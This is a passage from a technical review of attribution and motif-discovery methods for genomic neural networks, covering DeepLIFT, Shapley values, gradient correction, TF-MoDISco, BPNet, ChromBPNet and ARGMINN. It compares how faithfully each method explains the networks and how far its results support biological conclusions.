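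DeepLIFT has a further peculiarity, which is that its scores depend on how the network performs a calculation as well as on the result. Let *x*₁ ≥ 0 be the strength of an activator's motif and *x*₂ ≥ 0 that of a repressor's. These two formulas always give the same prediction:

max(0, *x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂)

max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − *x*₂)

With *x*₁ = 3, *x*₂ = 1 and a reference of zero for both, the prediction is 1. Basic DeepLIFT gives the motifs 1.5 and −0.5 if the network uses the first formula, but 2 and −1 if it uses the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues call this consistency implementation invariance and treat it as a requirement.

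They seem to be right about biological inference, because equivalent formulas represent the genome equally well. This is less clear for model explanation, since someone studying the network's internal parts may care which formula it uses. But although the formula affects DeepLIFT's scores, DeepLIFT doesn't report which formula the network uses.

### Choosing a reference sequence

Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has a prediction near zero, such as a black image. For DNA, there are three common choices:

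- An all-zeros grid has no base at any position. It is not a DNA sequence, and the network never encountered anything like it in training. Gradient times input uses this reference implicitly.
- A base-frequency reference puts the same fractions at every position, for example 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G.
- Shuffled references are scrambled copies of the sequence itself, usually ones that keep the number of each pair of neighbouring bases. The method averages the scores over many copies.

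Prakash and colleagues tested the options on simulated sequences based on open chromatin from five human cell lines. They scrambled each sequence but put the recognised motifs back in place, so they knew which positions should score highly. DeepLIFT consistently found the motifs better with shuffled references than with the other two, and the benefit levelled off at about 20 copies. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than the simpler gradient times input. The team suspected that the cause was its straight path, which passes through mixtures of letters, and found that predictions along the path could move away from the final value before reaching it. Jha and colleagues had reported similar trouble in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (2020), a study of how cells splice RNA.

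Maps score well on this test if they highlight the planted motifs, so it measures faithfulness only if the network uses all of those motifs. In silico mutagenesis scored slightly below DeepLIFT, and Prakash and colleagues offer two explanations. Changing one base may disrupt a motif too little to reveal its importance. Or some planted motifs may lack the surrounding features they need to matter, in which case the low mutagenesis scores were correct.

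Shuffling can also make shortcuts harder to find. Suppose the network predicts 40 reads for a sequence, 12 on average for its shuffled copies and 3 for typical closed DNA. The scores add up to 28 when measured against the shuffled copies and 37 when measured against closed DNA. The 9-read difference comes from whatever shuffling preserves, such as the share of G and C. Leaving that out may suit a biologist looking for motifs, but it removes much of the evidence an auditor needs to tell whether the network relies on base composition.

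### Shapley values and features that are unknown

Shapley values offer a more systematic way to divide credit. They come from game theory, where they split a group's winnings fairly among the players. In a model, the players are the *n* input features:

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ over all orders *R* of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. We reveal the features one at a time, in the order *R*, and *S* contains those that come before feature *i*. The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction when we learn *i*, and the formula averages this change over every possible order.

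A network can't run with half its inputs missing, so the unknown features need values from somewhere. Chen and colleagues compare two ways to supply them:

interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

observational: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

The interventional version fixes the known features at their values and draws the rest from the data regardless of those values, which can create combinations that never occur. The observational version draws the rest only from examples that match the known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

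The "interventional" version above concerns edits to the network's input, not to the cell's DNA, though its name could suggest otherwise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) distinguishes real-world features from the copies of them that a user feeds into a model, and this version intervenes on the copies.

### The scores for the three networks

In the earlier example, motifs A and B always occur together, the cell responds only to A, and three networks that compute 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b* fit the genome perfectly. Suppose half of all sequences contain both motifs, so *a* and *b* each have a mean of 0.5. Every network predicts 2 for a sequence with both motifs and 1 on average, and the difference of 1 is the credit to divide between the motifs.

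Take the interventional score for the 2*a* network. With nothing known, the expected prediction is 1. Learning that *a* = 1 raises it to 2, and learning *b* afterwards changes nothing. In the other order, learning *b* = 1 leaves the expectation at 1, because we still draw *a* independently, and then learning *a* raises it to 2. Motif A gets the whole unit in both orders. Chen and colleagues give a shortcut for linear models, where *β*ᵢ is the weight of feature *i* and *μ*ᵢ its mean:

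*φ*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)

For A this is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and for B it is 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.

In the observational calculation, by contrast, learning that *a* = 1 also reveals that *b* = 1, because the motifs always occur together, so the expected prediction rises to 2 for all three networks. Whichever motif we learn about first gets the full credit of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each motif 0.5.

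| Network | Interventional scores (A, B) | Observational scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2*a* | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2*b* | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| *a* + *b* | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The interventional scores distinguish the three networks, so they are suitable for explaining a model, but they don't fully determine the function it computes. A network that computes 2*ab*, and so requires both motifs, would get the same scores, (0.5, 0.5), as the network that adds them.

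The observational scores cannot distinguish these networks, and for 2*a* and 2*b* they are unfaithful because they give half the credit to a motif that the network ignores. Chen and colleagues show the same problem with real data. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from a health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The interventional score for BMI was zero, as it should be if an unused input must get no credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this rule as the dummy axiom. The observational scores gave BMI some importance because it correlates with features that the model used, such as waist size.

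Observational scores have a different advantage. They use the network only on sequences that occur in the genome, so they are the same for every network that predicts correctly on those sequences. This makes them "true to the data", in which A and B are equally informative, but not biologically valid, because they don't describe the cell.

Observational scores may still be more useful for planning an experiment. A biologist with interventional scores from the 2*b* network would test motif B, find no effect and perhaps give up, whereas with observational scores she would know to test both motifs.

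### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Researchers disagreed over which version of Shapley values was correct, and some saw the conflict as a flaw in Shapley values themselves. In response, Chen and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper that the choice depends on the purpose, and they gave an example for each version.

The first concerned rejected loan applicants who wanted to know what to change. The team used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to train a logistic regression to predict defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

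This result illustrates the idea more than it tests it. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly *β*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ), which is the interventional score, so the ranking was bound to do well. The measurement also didn't use the applicants' actual risk of default.

For biological discovery, the team used gene-expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' expression plus noise. The expression data kept their natural correlations, but the team knew which genes were responsible for the simulated response.

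They first trained a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it resembles the 2*a* or 2*b* network. When the team ranked genes by their average score, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes at each point in the list. A causal gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with one it had kept.

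Chen and colleagues then trained an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights that encourages it to share weight among correlated genes, as the *a* + *b* network does. Its interventional scores also recovered more causal genes than the lasso's. The improvement was similar to that from the observational calculation, which took six hours on a 2018 laptop, but the elastic net took only seconds.

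A researcher can spread credit among correlated features by changing either the score or the model. Either change makes the list less likely to omit the cause, but it also adds some features that aren't causes, and it doesn't identify which feature in a correlated group is the cause. The experiment was also a favourable case, because it used linear models and a response that was in fact a sum.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses "true to the model" and "true to the data" to describe the choice between interventional and observational scores. Observational scores are hard to compute for DNA because they require the probability of the rest of a sequence given any subset of its bases. Genomic studies often use DeepSHAP instead, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes as DeepLIFT averaged over many references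 to approximate Shapley values. When the references are shuffled sequences, the real bases replace those of a scrambled background that is not adjusted to fit them, so the scores are much closer to interventional ones. Many of the maps that biologists use for discovery are therefore of the type that Chen and colleagues recommend for explaining a model.

### Gradients that point away from DNA

Some noise in gradient maps comes from one-hot encoding, in which the four numbers at each position add up to 1. All non-negative combinations that add up to 1 form a simplex, with the real bases at its corners. The network accepts any four numbers, but no training example constrains its output when their sum isn't 1.

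Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that the gradient includes this unconstrained behaviour. They split it into a part that runs along the simplex and a part at right angles to it, and discard the latter. The perpendicular direction raises all four numbers equally, so removing it amounts to subtracting the average:

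*G*corrected(*i*,*s*) = *G*(*i*,*s*) − *μ*ᵢ, where *μ*ᵢ = ¼ Σₛ *G*(*i*,*s*)

Here is an invented example for a position that holds a G:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| After subtracting the mean of 5 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Gradient times input falls from 7 to 2, so a base that looked very important now looks only modestly important. But the gradient's estimate of the effect of replacing G with A is still −2 (5 − 7 before, 0 − 2 now). The estimate stays the same for any replacement, because subtracting the same number from all four entries does not change the differences between them.

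The 5 may have nothing to do with DNA. Adding 5 × (the sum of the four entries at this position − 1) to any network's output raises all four gradients by 5 but changes no prediction for real DNA, because the sum is then 1 and the extra term is zero. Two networks that make the same prediction for every possible DNA sequence can therefore have different maps, and the correction removes this difference. The corrected score is also easier to interpret, because it is three quarters of what in silico mutagenesis would give if the network's response were linear.

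Large perpendicular components are common. In networks that Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo trained on synthetic sequences, the gradient made an angle of more than 30° with the simplex at about 20–40% of positions, and more than 60° at about 5–15%. (The angle in the example is 76°.) Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, which is expected if the component is left over from before training. The correction consistently improved maps for synthetic data with known motif positions, and it rarely made maps for real data look worse.

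For biological inference, there is little reason not to apply the correction, because the component it discards describes inputs that no cell can contain. For model explanation, the correction removes no information about the network's predictions on DNA sequences, but if the explanation is meant to cover everything a user might feed in, the discarded component is a real property of the network. It matters, for instance, to someone investigating why integrated gradients behaves oddly with an all-zeros reference, since the path from that reference stays off the simplex until its last point.

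Even for DNA, a corrected gradient still points towards mixtures of letters, because only the corners of the simplex are real bases. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo also stress that the correction cannot remove other kinds of noise. Nagai and colleagues describe networks that do well on held-out sequences but whose predictions change erratically between similar DNA sequences, because the networks have fitted noise in the training data. In silico mutagenesis needs no gradient correction, but it will show these erratic changes. Smoothing them away would make the explanation less faithful to the network, because they are part of what it computes.

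### Training a network to have cleaner maps

An alternative is to find or train a network with less of this noise. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that 327 of 390 networks trained on a synthetic task passed a high threshold for accuracy. The quality of their maps varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy on the test data. The paper proposes choosing a network whose maps highlight the same short patterns across many sequences, but acknowledges that this may favour a network that has learned a few motifs well over one that has learned more.

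Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, change the training itself. An attribution prior is a penalty for having the wrong kind of attribution map:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × prior loss

Their prior uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a row of scores into waves of different frequencies. A motif produces a bump several bases wide, while scores that jump from base to base need high frequencies. If *m*ₖ is the share of the map at frequency *k*, then

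prior loss = 1 − Σₖ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

where the weight *w*ₖ is 1 for low frequencies and shrinks above a cutoff. The cutoff corresponds to the assumption that no motif is shorter than six or seven bases. During training, the team calculated the penalty from gradients, which are quick to compute. Afterwards they evaluated the networks with DeepSHAP, so the improvements were not limited to the scores they had penalised.

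| Measure | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy for binding of the protein SPI1 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Similarity of SPI1 maps across random starts (higher is better) | 95.6 | 134.3 |
| Share of importance inside planted motifs, simulated SPI1 data | 0.218 | 0.659 |
| Share of importance at binding sites from a separate experiment, for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 0.689 | 0.787 |

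The first three rows use networks that predict a yes-or-no label, and the last uses networks that predict a full binding profile. The separate experiment was ChIP-nexus, which locates bound proteins more precisely than ChIP-seq. This experiment is the strongest evidence here for biological inference because it comes from outside the network. The prior also helped with discovery, since two known motifs for the protein Nanog appeared in the results only when the team used it.

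Better prediction alone does not make attribution maps match the measured binding regions more closely. L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, improved SPI1 accuracy more than the prior did, but the resulting maps matched those regions less well than maps from a network trained with no penalty at all.

The gradient correction leaves the network unchanged, but training with an attribution prior produces a new network, and a faithful map of the new network may not describe the old one. That is fine for a biologist who only wants to find motifs and can use whichever network helps most. But if a clinic already uses the old network to assess mutations, the cleaner map from a retrained network would explain a model that the clinic does not use.

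Base composition is the hardest case. Tseng and colleagues simulated SPI1 data in which the positive sequences had up to 4 percentage points more G and C in the background than the negative ones. As this difference grew, ordinary networks relied on it more, while networks with the prior resisted it, even though it helped identify positive sequences. The prior's penalty may explain this. A network that counts G and C gives those letters positive scores and A and T negative ones, so its map changes sign every few bases, a pattern the prior discourages.

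Tseng and colleagues measured this reliance from the attribution scores, so the network may still have used composition even though the attribution map no longer showed it. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have deliberately altered attribution maps while barely changing a model's predictions. The prior also improved accuracy and agreement with ChIP-nexus, so its overall effect was probably not just to hide what the network used. To settle the question for composition, one could change the background letters in the input, keep the motifs and see whether the prediction changes.

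Even if the network no longer uses composition, composition may still affect regulation in the cell. The prior builds in the assumption that motifs drive regulation, so a map full of motifs from a network with that prior is weak evidence that composition doesn't matter. If networks with and without the prior predict about equally well, the genomic data are not enough to settle whether composition matters. A reporter assay could settle it by testing the same motifs in backgrounds with different amounts of G and C.

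## Motif summaries and why genomics settled on them

An attribution map explains one prediction for one sequence. A network trained on 150,000 regions has 150,000 maps for each thing it predicts, far more than anyone can read. Most genomics papers therefore condense the maps into a list of motifs that repeatedly score highly. The list is easier to check, but it leaves out some of what the network computes.

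### Reading motifs from the filters

An older method uses the filters in the first convolutional layer instead of the maps. Researchers draw a filter's weights as if they were a motif, or average the stretches of DNA that activate the filter most strongly. They then search a database of known motifs for similar patterns, often with a program called Tomtom.

Klie and colleagues looked for known motifs in the filters of their trained plant-promoter networks. They had set 78 first-layer filters to known plant motifs before training, so finding those motifs again mainly confirmed that training had left them in place. In the network trained on tobacco and maize scores together, only ten filters had a significant match.

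An ordinary network often spreads one motif across several filters. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) argue in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* that this leaves individual filters redundant or uninformative.

Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, demonstrated the problem with simulated sequences whose labels depended only on the motif of the protein SPI1. Four of the eight filters in an ordinary network matched SPI1, and even the best match was weak. The team then made sequences that had no SPI1 motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the filters. The network's accuracy fell from 88% to 55%. The odd patterns in the filters therefore affected the network's predictions, even though they had nothing to do with the simulated biology.

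### How TF-MoDISco builds a motif

TF-MoDISco starts from attribution scores instead of filters. Backpropagated scores such as DeepLIFT's combine information from all the units in the network, so a motif spread over many filters should still appear as one high-scoring stretch of DNA. The program collects these stretches, called seqlets, and groups similar ones.

To find seqlets, the program adds up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence. It compares the totals with those from shuffled sequences, or from a fitted noise distribution, and keeps the windows that stand out. But by default, it adjusts the threshold until between 3% and 20% of windows pass, so even a network that had learned nothing would produce seqlets, which later steps would have to remove. If the network predicts several things, such as the binding of four proteins, the program first sorts the seqlets by which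 predictions they raise or lower.

The next step measures how similar the seqlets are. Shrikumar and colleagues first tried correlation, but found that it gives large scores too much influence. They replaced it with this measure for two rows of scores *u* and *v*:

similarity = Σᵢ [min(|*u*ᵢ|, |*v*ᵢ|) × sign(*u*ᵢ) × sign(*v*ᵢ)] / Σᵢ max(|*u*ᵢ|, |*v*ᵢ|)

In their example, *u* is (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). It agrees at one position with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) and at six positions with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1). Its correlation with the first row is nevertheless higher (0.98 versus 0.87), while the new measure is higher for the second (7/11 versus 4/11).

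The program slides one seqlet in each pair past the other, tries both DNA strands and keeps the best alignment. It also compares hypothetical scores, which estimate what the other three bases would have scored at each position. These help match seqlets that contain different bases but in which the network was responding to the same pattern. For gradient times input, the hypothetical scores are the gradients.

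A community-detection algorithm then groups seqlets that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. It doesn't require the number of motifs in advance. Later steps split clusters that seem to mix two patterns and merge near-duplicates. The program disbands any cluster with fewer than 30 seqlets, moving each seqlet to the most similar surviving cluster or discarding it if none is similar enough.

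Finally, the program aligns the seqlets in each cluster and averages them. Suppose that a cluster has three seqlets, and that the third came from the opposite strand as GCTATCT. Reading it from the other strand gives AGATAGC, which lines up with the other two. The numbers are invented attribution scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seqlet 1 | A 1 | G 6 | A 5 | T 6 | A 4 | A 2 | C 0 |
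| Seqlet 2 | T 0 | G 5 | A 5 | T 5 | A 3 | A 1 | C 0 |
| Seqlet 3 | A 2 | G 7 | A 5 | T 7 | A 5 | G 0 | C 0 |
| **Average score** | A 1 | G 6 | A 5 | T 6 | A 4 | A 1 | C 0 |
| **Base frequency** | A 67%, T 33% | G 100% | A 100% | T 100% | A 100% | A 67%, G 33% | C 100% |

A base that is absent from a seqlet counts as zero, so the A at position 1 averages (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. The row of average scores is a contribution weight matrix, and the row of frequencies is a position frequency matrix, the traditional way to describe a motif. The two matrices differ at position 7, where every seqlet has a C but the C contributes nothing to the prediction. A researcher would trim the uninformative end, search a database such as JASPAR for a match and probably label the result "GATA".

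### BPNet and the spacing of Nanog sites

Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, used this procedure to study Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, four transcription factors that help keep mouse embryonic stem cells pluripotent (able to become any cell type in the body). The team used ChIP-nexus to measure where each protein binds, and trained a convolutional network, BPNet, on 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases each.

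For each protein, BPNet predicts the total number of reads in a region and how they are distributed along it. On held-out chromosomes, the predicted positions of strong signal matched the data about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. BPNet predicted the totals less well, with a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and measured totals, compared with 0.94 between repeats. The team computed DeepLIFT scores for the distribution, so the motifs describe the output that BPNet predicts well. They used an all-zeros reference because the resulting scores agreed best with in silico mutagenesis.

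TF-MoDISco returned 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long (over 40 bases), and most of these overlapped repeated sequences, often the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical along their whole length, so their frequency matrices looked like very long motifs. The contribution weight matrices highlighted only the shorter parts that affected predicted binding, for the same reason that the C at position 7 disappears in the example above.

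The team chose 11 representatives by hand from the other 33 patterns. Two were motifs for Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins that were not in the training data. Further ChIP-nexus experiments confirmed that these proteins bind to these motifs.

Nanog's motif had been hard to determine. *A Biophysical Model for Analysis of Transcription Factor Interaction* (2009) noted that the published motifs for Oct4, Sox2 and Nanog were remarkably similar, and suggested that motif-finding programs might be confusing the three because the proteins often occupy the same regions. Running MEME, a standard program of the time, on regions bound by only one of the three produced a different Nanog motif. This did not establish the correct motif, because other studies had reported still others.

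BPNet gave three related Nanog motifs and an unexpected pattern around the main one. In the contribution weight matrix, A and T bases near the motif had raised scores at regular intervals. The frequency matrix showed no such pattern, so these bases were not unusually common, but they raised predicted Nanog binding when present. The interval averaged 10.5 bases, about one turn of the double helix, so sites at this spacing are on the same side of the molecule. Avsec and colleagues suggest that proteins on the same side may help each other bind, or that Nanog may bind more readily to the exposed side of DNA wrapped around histones.

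The spacing also appears in evidence that depends less on the network. Nanog motifs in the genome tend to be multiples of about 10.5 bases apart, although BPNet helped decide which sites counted as motifs. More importantly, the measured ChIP-nexus signal rises and falls with the distance between sites. *MEPP*, a statistical method from 2022, used ChIP-seq measurements of Nanog binding and found that Sox2 motifs tend to recur about every 10 bases around Nanog sites.

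The team then used BPNet to predict how pairs of motifs affect each other. The predictions suggested that Sox2 motifs help Nanog bind nearby but Nanog motifs do not help Sox2. To test this in cells, they picked a region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other, and measured binding in three independent cell lines for each edit.

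| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the edit, and reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, and reduced nearby |

All four results matched BPNet's predictions. This is direct evidence that, at this site, the Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind but the Nanog motif does not help Sox2. It is weaker evidence for the 10.5-base rule, because the edits destroyed motifs without moving them. A more direct test would insert five bases between two Nanog sites, putting them on opposite sides of the helix, and then ten.

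### What the approach finds in 2026

Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, applied the same steps to 817,740 cells from 12 human fetal organs. They used ChromBPNet, a relative of BPNet that predicts accessibility and corrects for the bias of the ATAC-seq enzyme. They trained five networks for each of 189 cell types, 945 in all, and merged the networks' motifs into one list of 508.

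More than half of the 508 motifs are composites, in which two binding sites lie close together. Another 38 resemble nothing in the databases. Fifteen have negative scores, meaning they lower predicted accessibility. In several organs, these fifteen make up more than a third of all motif occurrences. Biologists already knew that repressive proteins bind many of them, but not that the motifs reduce accessibility in so many cell types.

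Evidence from outside the networks supports some of the findings. One composite matches a known element called Coordinator, and the networks predicted the strongest effect when its two parts were 5 bases apart. X-ray crystallography had already shown that the proteins that bind these parts need this spacing to touch. Liu and colleagues also compared their motifs with expression-linked variants (eQTLs). Variants in positive motifs tended to lower expression and variants in negative motifs tended to raise it, as one would expect if the variants damage the motifs. But only a small fraction of eQTL variants fell in any motif on the list.

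A second recent study looks at sites that only loosely resemble a motif. Traditional software scores every stretch of DNA by how well its letters match a motif, but a threshold loose enough to include weak sites also includes many that do nothing. Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, instead looked for stretches that resemble the contribution weight matrix and also have high contribution scores in their own sequence. They trained a ChromBPNet network on accessibility in mouse stem cells and checked its motif sites against separate ChIP-nexus data.

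Even the weaker Oct4-Sox2 sites usually showed binding. The 5,000 best letter matches among the sites that only the traditional scan had found showed almost no binding. The team also tested a weak site, with mismatches at 5 of its 15 positions, in an enhancer within the gene *Btbd11*. Changing two of the site's bases in living cells significantly reduced accessibility around it, though not exactly as the network had predicted.

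Motif lists also depend on the assay. Weilert and colleagues trained a second network on protein binding in the same 154,827 regions. Both networks learned motifs for Oct4-Sox2, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3, but only the binding network learned Nanog's. The team concluded that Nanog doesn't open chromatin in these cells. The motif's absence alone would be weak evidence for this, but earlier experiments had also found that removing Nanog has relatively little effect on accessibility.

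### Why the field converged on motifs

The methods' developers state some of the premises in the argument for motif summaries, and the others are inferences from how researchers use the tools.

Most users want to learn about cells, not networks. Tseng and colleagues describe the common goal of genomic networks as finding the code that controls the genome, and the BPNet team presents its work as a way to uncover motifs and their arrangement. In *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* (2026), researchers trained one network on normal immune cells and another on cells without the protein MORC3 to learn what MORC3 does. The TF-MoDISco note is an exception, because its particular interest is "understanding the recurring patterns learned by the model", which means explaining the model. TF-MoDISco's stated aim therefore differs from the usual reason for running it. Because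 the output looks the same for both purposes, researchers can switch between them within a paper without saying so.

Genomics also has a natural unit of explanation in the motif, a pattern of a few neighbouring bases that a protein binds. The protein binds them whether or not anyone has trained a network, so a motif can describe a physical interaction correctly or incorrectly. In the composite Oct4-Sox2 motif, the bases with high contribution scores are those that the proteins contact in a crystal structure of Sox2 with Oct1, a relative of Oct4. But a motif identifies a protein less precisely than a label such as "GATA1" suggests, because related proteins bind similar motifs. Liu and colleagues therefore usually name only the family. For the same reason, *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025), another ChromBPNet study, warns that its assignments of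 motifs to proteins still need experimental confirmation.

The developers argue that ordinary filters don't correspond to motifs. The SPI1 simulation supports this for common training methods, but not for neural networks in general. Nagai and colleagues report that first-layer filters learn stable motifs under strong architectural constraints, such as large pooling or highly nonlinear activations. The argument is also only about single filters, so it gives a good reason not to read filters one at a time, but it doesn't show that a more careful study of the network's internal parts would fail.

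Judging from practice, another advantage of summaries based on inputs and outputs is that they allow comparisons between networks. Filter 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, whereas two contribution weight matrices are easy to align. Liu and colleagues could not have merged 945 networks otherwise. The comparison still depends partly on architecture, because DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The scores also depend on the reference input, for which the BPNet team used all zeros and later work from the same laboratory used shuffled sequences.

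Researchers can also check a motif against a database or with a lab experiment. The database check is much weaker, because a match shows that some protein can bind the pattern, but not that it does so in these cells or that the binding matters. Databases are also biased towards what biologists already know, and they don't help with the 38 unresolved motifs in the fetal atlas.

Laboratory tests are more informative. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025) found that motifs for the proteins TEAD4 and TFAP2C work together in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which give rise to the placenta. For a reporter assay, they took a 200-base enhancer with one motif of each kind and mutated the two bases in each motif that had the highest BPNet scores. Mutating either motif sharply reduced the enhancer's activity,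 and mutating both almost abolished it. The motif summary made this experiment easy to design because it reduced a large network to two short sequences that the researchers could mutate.

Finally, researchers were looking for motifs before deep learning. *Negative Example Aided Transcription Factor Binding Site Search* (2011) already cites several surveys and benchmarks of motif-finding programs. Motif databases, comparison tools and the custom of drawing motifs as stacked letters were in place when neural networks arrived. TF-MoDISco can even use MEME to start its clusters. This history does not make motif summaries more accurate, but it probably made them easier to adopt, although none of these developers gives it as a reason.

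The new methods changed what counts as a motif. MEME searches for patterns that occur more often than expected, while TF-MoDISco searches for patterns that affect a model's predictions. BPNet could therefore pick up bases around Nanog sites that influenced its predictions without being common.

Together, these premises make a good case for using motif lists as a source of biological hypotheses, but a weaker one for using them to explain networks, because a list can omit much of what the network computes even if every motif in it is true.

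### What a motif list leaves out

A motif can be missing from the summary even if the network uses it, and rare motifs are the easiest to lose. To save memory, the BPNet team capped the clustering step at 50,000 seqlets per protein. Suppose the network uses a motif all fifty times it occurs in the data. If such a cap removes half the seqlets, about 25 copies of the motif remain, which is below the minimum of 30, and the program disbands the cluster. Some uncommon motifs do survive, such as a relatively rare one in BPNet's list that two copies of Oct4 bind together.

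Motif summaries also miss patterns without a fixed shape, most clearly base composition, because the program needs seqlets that line up. If a network's prediction rises slightly with each G or C across 1,000 bases, each base's score may be too small for any window to pass the threshold, even though the total is large. Weilert and colleagues deleted every mapped motif from their regions and found that the network still predicted some accessibility, which they attribute to features such as the share of G and C. This remainder was about as large as the separate effects of all the motifs added together. The team measured predictions, not cells, so the result describes only the network, but a motif list would still leave it out.

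The largest part of the predicted accessibility in that analysis came from cooperation between motifs. Strong Oct4-Sox2 sites had about 35% more effect in their natural surroundings than alone in random DNA, while the effect of weak sites increased roughly threefold. A contribution weight matrix averages over all surroundings, so it cannot show that the same site matters in one place and hardly at all in another.

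A composite motif's presence on a list also doesn't show that its two halves cooperate. Liu and colleagues tested 138 composites by inserting the halves into other sequences, separately and together. For 67 of them, the predicted effect of the two halves together was significantly greater than the sum of their separate effects on a logarithmic scale. The other 71 look similar on the list, but the team found no significant evidence that the network does more than add the two effects.

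*ChromBPNet* reports more optimistically that a fairly compact set of motifs is sufficient to predict accessibility accurately. That may be true if the set comes with rules for combining the motifs, but a list alone seems insufficient. The BPNet team used simple linear models to predict how accessibility changes when cells lose Oct4 or Sox2. A model that used the activity of BPNet's final convolution layer did better than one that used the list of motif sites, so the layer contained useful information that the list did not.

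How much these omissions matter depends on the goal. A biologist choosing a protein to test next can work from an incomplete list of motifs, but such a list isn't enough to explain why a network scored a patient's mutation as harmful. The reason may be a rare pattern, the base composition or an interaction that the summary has averaged away.

### ARGMINN, a network built from readable motifs

Tseng and colleagues designed ARGMINN (Analysis of Regulatory Genomics via Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Networks) as a network whose parts are meant to be motifs from the start, instead of one that has to be summarised after training. They criticise TF-MoDISco as slow and delicate, and say that recovering motifs with such a pipeline typically takes over ten times as long as training the network.

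ARGMINN's first layer is an ordinary set of convolution filters with two extra penalties:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ*₁ × overlap penalty + *λ*₂ × (sum of absolute filter weights)

The overlap penalty discourages filters from learning the same motif by penalizing them for responding to the same bases. At each position, the training program finds the most active filter and compares it with every other filter that is active nearby. The penalty for each pair is the other filter's activity multiplied by the total size of each filter's weights on the bases they share. If the activity is 2 and the weight totals are 3 and 4, the penalty is 24. If either filter has zero weight on the shared bases, the penalty is zero, so filters can still respond to adjacent bases.

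The second part combines the motifs with a modified form of attention. Every attention layer in ARGMINN reads the filter outputs directly, so a high attention weight corresponds to a specific motif at a specific position. In an ordinary network, each attention layer works on the output of the previous one, so the connection to particular bases becomes hard to follow. ARGMINN's layers store their results in a running memory, a list of 128 numbers, which the network uses to make its prediction.

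This worked well on simulated data. ARGMINN found the SPI1 motif once, while TF-MoDISco, applied to an ordinary network, reported 17 versions of it and 10 patterns that matched nothing in the simulation. Results on real data were mixed. The last column of the table gives the share of known sites that ARGMINN located. In the real data, a site counts as known if a separate experiment found signs of a bound protein there.

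| Data | ARGMINN accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | Known sites found by ARGMINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1, simulated | 89.8% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| REST (a two-part motif), simulated | 88.3% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| CTCF binding, liver cell line | 76.9% | 77.5% | 3.8% |
| Accessibility, liver cell line | 73.0% | 73.0% | 1.4% |
| Accessibility, leukaemia cell line | 76.2% | 76.8% | 1.4% |

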